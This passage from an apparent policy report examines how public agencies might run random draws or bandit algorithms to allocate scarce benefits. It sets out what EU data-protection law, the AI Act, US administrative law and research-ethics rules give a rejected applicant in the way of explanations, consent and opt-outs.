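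People who had won funding were more supportive than those who hadn't. Losing may turn people against a lottery, but the survey cannot show that. Only 30% of the applicants from 2013 to 2018 replied, and those who felt cheated may have been more or less likely than others to do so. Of the 2019 applicants, 68% replied, but they did not yet know whether they had won. The overall figure of 63% therefore includes many people whose views could not yet have been affected by the outcome of their application.

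Disappointment is unusually easy to study in a lottery, because chance decides who loses. Suppose an agency surveyed 500 winners and 500 losers from the same equal-chance draw, and everyone replied. As in a randomized pilot, a clear difference between the two groups would show the effect of losing. The agency would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap of 9 percentage points. It should also survey everyone before the draw, to check whether unhappy losers were less likely to answer the survey afterward.

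### When a computer makes the draw

There is very little research on draws run by an algorithm. Researchers do not seem to have published any experiment in which they tell people that an algorithm gave them a worse-looking option in order to learn, and then ask whether they accept it. Nor does any study seem to compare reactions to a human official drawing lots, a computer running an equal-chance lottery, and a bandit algorithm that changes the odds as results come in. Studies of trials offer some clues, but their participants usually judge a doctor, a manager or a government, and both groups in the trial get a reasonable option, unlike the woman in the training example, who got nothing.

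Real cases in which software ran the experiment are at most weak evidence that people object to randomization. Meyer and colleagues describe how Pearson Education randomly gave students at different schools one of three versions of its teaching software. Two versions showed encouraging messages and the third showed none. The company faced public criticism after the media reported this, although nobody was known to have complained about the earlier software, which also had no messages. Students without the messages attempted more problems, so giving them to everyone would probably have been a mistake. But people learned about the experiment from the news afterward, so they may have been angry about the secrecy, and the case doesn't show how they would have reacted to an honest explanation beforehand.

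Esade's article ends with Simonsohn's advice that companies tell users about their experiments, since people will not mind as long as the policies are harmless. This prediction is based on surveys about imaginary companies. *Public attitudes towards social media field experiments* is a little closer to real cases, because it asked 499 people about the ethics of four experiments that academics had carried out on social media. It warns that such research could deepen the divide between liberals' and conservatives' attitudes to science. But its participants also judged descriptions of research, and an experiment on social media posts is a poor guide to how people would react to losing a benefit.

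Agencies have reason to be cautious about filling the gap by asking a language model how the public would react. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with 150 people in situations where four people share ten items, such as pirates dividing treasure. The study told each participant, human or model, which items they would get, then asked whether the share was acceptable or whether they would rather swap with someone else. The models matched individual people's answers only 55% to 67% of the time, and newer, more capable models did no better than small ones. People also disagree with one another, so even a perfect model of public opinion would not score 100%. But the models were consistently stricter than people about what counts as fair, and unlike people, they almost never accepted a swap that helped someone else but left them worse off.

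The study doesn't test lotteries, because the shares were fixed before anyone judged them. A model's answers in the study therefore can't show whether people would accept an unequal share from a fair draw.

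## Legal rights to an explanation and to refuse an experiment

The woman who ranked 970th for a training place would have got one of the 1,000 places if the agency had not kept 50 of them for an exploratory draw, which she lost. No court in the European Union or the United States seems to have decided a case like hers, so some of her legal rights must be inferred from rules written for other kinds of decision.

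### Automated decisions under EU data protection law

In the EU, a person's strongest rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An agency may make such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Consent is a weak basis here because, according to the GDPR's recitals, consent to a public authority's request is unlikely to be freely given. The agency would therefore probably need a law authorising such decisions.

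Whether a decision was solely automated depends on what officials did. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Article 22 of the GDPR would probably still apply if an official routinely approved the computer's list. Using random draws to collect data also makes real human review less likely, because an official who overrules a draw spoils the data.

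If Article 22 applies, Article 15 entitles her to meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court of Justice clarified this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. The court suggested that a company could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

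Even if officials really made the decision, the woman can ask for a copy of her personal data, which probably includes her score, her rank and any random number the agency attached to her file.

### Whether "at random" is a sufficient explanation

The test in C-203/22 is easy to apply to the training places, although the ruling did not involve chance. If the woman's score had ranked her 20 positions higher, she would have been guaranteed a training place. Once she was in the draw, nothing in her file affected the result. A letter saying only that she had lost a random draw would be true but would leave out the ranking, the part of the procedure that used her data.

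The agency could write instead: "We gave 950 of our 1,000 places to the applicants our model ranked highest. You ranked 970th. We drew the other 50 from everyone else, to check whether the model overlooks people. You had a 1.2% chance and were not drawn." This would probably satisfy the court. But she could also work out from it that she would have had a place if all 1,000 had gone by rank, which the agency may not want to disclose.

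"You were selected at random" is closest to a sufficient explanation in a lottery where everyone eligible has an equal chance, because nothing else about a person affects the outcome. In a weighted draw, the agency would also have to explain what set the odds. Under Thompson sampling, the odds depend partly on other people's results, which the agency could describe in general terms without revealing anyone's data.

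The words "actually applied" also mean that the agency needs a record of the woman's case. A general description of the scheme would not tell her whether the agency had entered her in the draw.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act adds a second right to an explanation. Article 86, as the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk reproduces it, applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems. A person who is significantly affected, and who considers that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

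This right to an explanation covers decisions that officials make with a computer's help, which Article 22 of the GDPR often does not cover. But the right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, concludes that the right matters only when the GDPR gives no right to an explanation.

An annex to the Act lists the high-risk systems, including those that decide who gets essential public benefits or access to vocational training. It also covers systems that assess health risks posed by people entering a country, so Greece's border-testing system would probably count if it were launched under the Act. Random tax audits probably fall outside the list, since a recital says that tax authorities' administrative work is not law enforcement. A program that only draws lots is probably not an AI system, because the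 Act's definition requires a system to infer its outputs from its inputs.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. Only one standard had appeared by October, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updates.

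| Part of the AI Act | What it requires | Start date for the annex's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Article 86 | An explanation on request | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 60 and 61 | Conditions for real-world tests, including consent | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 12 | Systems that can record events automatically | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26 | Telling people that a high-risk system is in use, and keeping its logs for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |

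Article 86 therefore applies in December 2026, but the woman probably cannot rely on it yet. The article that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful that any system legally counts as high-risk before then. The European Union also exempted high-risk systems already in service by that date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though public authorities must make such systems comply by 2 August 2030. If this exemption covers Article 86, as its wording suggests, an agency that launched its system in 2026 may not have to give her an explanation under the AI Act for nearly four years.

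It is unclear how the exemption applies to a system that keeps learning. Updating the odds as results come in is probably not a change of design, since the system was built to do that, but adding a random draw to a system that had only ranked people probably is one.

The logging duties are also less specific than an auditor would want. Article 12 requires records that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but it does not mention selection probabilities, seeds or whether chance decided a case. An agency could hardly explain the main elements of a random decision without these records, so it has an indirect reason to keep them. If it deletes them after six months, anyone who complains later may be too late to use them.

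### When exploration counts as testing

The AI Act gives people much stronger rights when they take part in a test. *Article 60*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires their informed consent. Law enforcement tests are exempt if asking for consent would prevent the test, but then the test must not harm participants. The organisers need a supervisory authority's approval, and a test can normally last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. Under *Article 61*, people can refuse or withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged. The organisers must also tell them how to ask for the system's decision to be reversed or disregarded.

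These rights would be valuable to the woman, but she probably does not have them. The European Union allows this kind of test only before a system goes on the market or into service, and the Act defines it as temporary. Exploration is ongoing and takes place in a system already in use, so the natural reading is that it does not count as testing, although no provision explicitly excludes it.

Oddly, an applicant would have more power to refuse a random draw in a six-month trial of an unfinished system than to refuse the same draw in a finished system that runs for ten years. The drafters seem to have assumed that testing stops when use begins, but a bandit algorithm keeps experimenting for as long as it is in use.

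Finished systems will have to meet other requirements from December 2027, one of which may encourage exploration. Article 15 requires high-risk systems that keep learning in use to reduce the risk that biased outputs will distort their later inputs. A random draw is one way to do this, because it produces data on people the model would have passed over. But the article gives no rights to people who lose places because of the draw.

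### Reasons for a decision in the United States

If the woman had applied to a US federal agency, the Administrative Procedure Act would generally entitle her to prompt notice of the refusal and a brief statement of the grounds. A court could also set the decision aside if it was "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court required an agency to show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. These rules do not bind state agencies, which run many benefit programmes under their own states' laws.

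No fact about the two applicants explains why the man ranked 3,200th got a place and the woman did not, but the agency can give reasons for the procedure, such as why it needs to explore and why it set aside 50 places. Random selection can be lawful. Congress required it for diversity visas, and the courts enforced that requirement. The agency's position would be much weaker if a statute required it to choose the applicants most likely to benefit.

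Henderson and colleagues note that lawyers disagree about how the rule against arbitrary decisions applies to learning algorithms. On one reading, a decision should rest on real causes and not on misleading correlations, even if those predict well. Their example is a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma. The data showed this pattern only because doctors had treated asthmatic patients quickly and thoroughly. An agency that used such a model to allocate care would give the lowest priority to some of the patients in most danger.

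A court might ask whether an algorithm used forbidden factors, considered required ones and reached a reasoned decision. According to Henderson and colleagues, existing bandit methods are poorly suited to meeting these requirements. Some restrict which options the algorithm may choose, but whether a choice is legal often depends on why it was made. Others keep to a limit only on average, which may not be enough for sensitive decisions. Correcting a system while it is running is also hard. If it has been relying on applicants' gender, deleting gender from the file may not help, because other information there can reveal it.

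Random draws can help with part of this problem because they can show whether the training itself helps people. That evidence can make later decisions easier to justify, even though the agency cannot give the woman a personal reason for a random decision.

### Due process for benefits

The US Constitution requires fair procedures before the government takes away someone's property, which can include a government benefit. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients notice of its reasons and a hearing before it stops their payments. Later decisions have been less demanding. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh how much is at stake for the person, how likely a mistake is, how much additional safeguards would help, and what those safeguards would cost the government.

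These cases probably don't help the woman. The Constitution protects only benefits to which a person is legally entitled, and she merely hoped to win one of a limited number of training places. Her position would be different if the agency had refused her food assistance that the law guarantees to everyone who qualifies, although the Supreme Court has not settled whether first-time applicants have the same protection as people already receiving a benefit. More fundamentally, the agency can't refuse a guaranteed benefit as an experiment unless the law allows it to.

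If she did get a hearing, she could use it to check whether the agency had ranked her correctly and run an honest draw, but not to argue that she deserved to win.

### A research rule with two exits

American research ethics rules would not give her a right to refuse either. The Common Rule, the main federal rule, generally requires informed consent and ethics board review for federally conducted or funded research on people. But it defines research as work designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, so an agency that explores only to improve its own ranking could argue it is not doing research.

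Work that does count as research may still be exempt from the federal rules. Since the 1980s, these rules have exempted studies conducted or supported by a federal department that examine public benefit and service programmes. The exemption covers changes to the programmes, to how people apply and to how much they receive. The department must now list the project on a public website before it starts, but nobody has to ask the participants for consent.

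Other laws can still stop a harmful experiment. One statute bars the US health department from funding research that endangers participants' physical, mental or emotional well-being unless they consent in writing. Courts can also review the government's reasons for approving one. In the early 1990s, California cut welfare payments across the state as an experiment and kept a control group at the old rate. A federal appeals court ruled in *Beno v. Shalala* (1994) that the health department had approved this without properly considering objections, including that some recipients were unable to work. The ruling made the government answer these objections but did not give recipients a right to opt out.

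### The case for asking first

The strongest argument for consent is that people have a right to decide what others do with their bodies and private lives. MacKay adds in *The Ethics of Public Policy Experiments* that asking for consent makes an experiment more open, helps protect people's welfare and builds trust. Consent matters more when the participants have little power. He quotes the economist Angus Deaton's complaint that nearly all American welfare trials involve richer, better-educated and paler people experimenting on poorer, less-educated and darker ones.

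MacKay nevertheless thinks that governments can often run experiments without consent. A legislature may introduce a basic income for everyone without asking each resident, so he argues that it may also test one. He sets three conditions: the institution must have authority over that area of policy, collecting the data must not violate anyone's rights, and there must be a strong reason not to ask for consent. Surveys and interviews would normally still need consent. An aid organisation has no right to govern anyone, so on this account the International Rescue Committee would normally have needed jobseekers' consent for its trial in Jordan.

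The first condition is harder to meet than it looks, because an agency has less authority than a legislature. If the law requires an agency to fill training places by merit, the agency cannot justify a lottery by citing the legislature's right to govern.

One strong reason not to ask for consent is that the people who agree may differ from those who refuse. Suppose an agency tests a new kind of job support and 60% of people agree to take part. With the support, 36% of them find work, but only 21% of those who refused would have done so. The trial would measure a success rate of 36%, but the rate if everyone received the support would be 30%. In the extreme case of random tax audits, if 15% of taxpayers understate their income and all of them refuse an audit, the agency will find no underpayment.

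When places are scarce, a right to refuse could end the experiment. The draw took places from the 50 people ranked 951st to 1,000th. If all of them opted out and were placed by rank alone, they would take all 50 places and leave none for the draw.

### Notice, opting out and limits on harm

Notice is the easiest protection to provide, though it alone would not have given the woman a place. An agency can tell every applicant before the deadline that it will fill 5% of places by chance, and why, without biasing the draw much. MacKay argues that governments must inform the residents affected, listen to their concerns and respond to them, even when consent is not required. The applicants might suggest a smaller draw, or one limited to people near the cut-off.

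A right to opt out of an experiment works best when an agency is choosing between versions of a service that is not scarce, because anyone who objects can have the ordinary version. In the EU, the GDPR may already provide a limited form of this right. When an authority processes personal data on public-interest grounds, people can object for reasons specific to their situation. The authority must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. It is unclear whether wanting to stay out of an experiment would be reason enough. The authority might also be able to argue that it cannot assess an application without the data.

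| Type of draw | Notice | Right to opt out | Limit on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce training places | Before people apply | Could leave no places to draw | A small draw, or an early second chance |
| Random tax audits | A general announcement, then a letter to those picked | People who cheat would refuse | Shorter audits, or compensation for honest taxpayers |
| Versions of a service | Before people are assigned | Workable, with some bias | Nothing worse than the ordinary service |

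A limit on harm protects people who never read the notice, but it is hard to define. By MacKay's standard, nobody should get a policy expected to be worse than the best one the agency could sustain. He discusses a trial in Nairobi in which researchers working for the World Bank and the city's water company tested ways to get households in poor settlements to pay their bills. One was to send a disconnection notice, then cut off the water if the household still did not pay. He thinks the trial probably met his standard, because the company seems to have had no duty to supply people who did not pay. This is a weakness in the standard, because it allows an organisation that owes people little to do them a lot of harm. A better limit would also rule out some harms, such as leaving a family without water, whatever the organisation owes.

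Under a reasonable limit, the woman would wait for a place instead of losing it. The agency could promise a place on the next course to everyone displaced by the draw. This would work for a single experiment. But if the agency allocated 50 places by lot on every course and never added more places, the number of people waiting would grow by 50 each time.

Agencies that award benefits without a fixed number of places have an easier option, which is to explore only in ways that help people. Esposito, Gaudet and Leadholm (2024), in *Four Ways to Ensure Ethical Experimentation with AI in the Public Sector*, describe a tool that their company, Nava, was developing to identify families who qualify for benefits. They consider wrongly telling a family that it does not qualify much worse than the opposite mistake, so they plan to have caseworkers check everyone the tool marks as ineligible. An agency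 without enough staff to check every refusal could check a random sample and pay the claims that its model had wrongly rejected. The agency would learn where the model fails, and nobody would lose a benefit because of the random selection.
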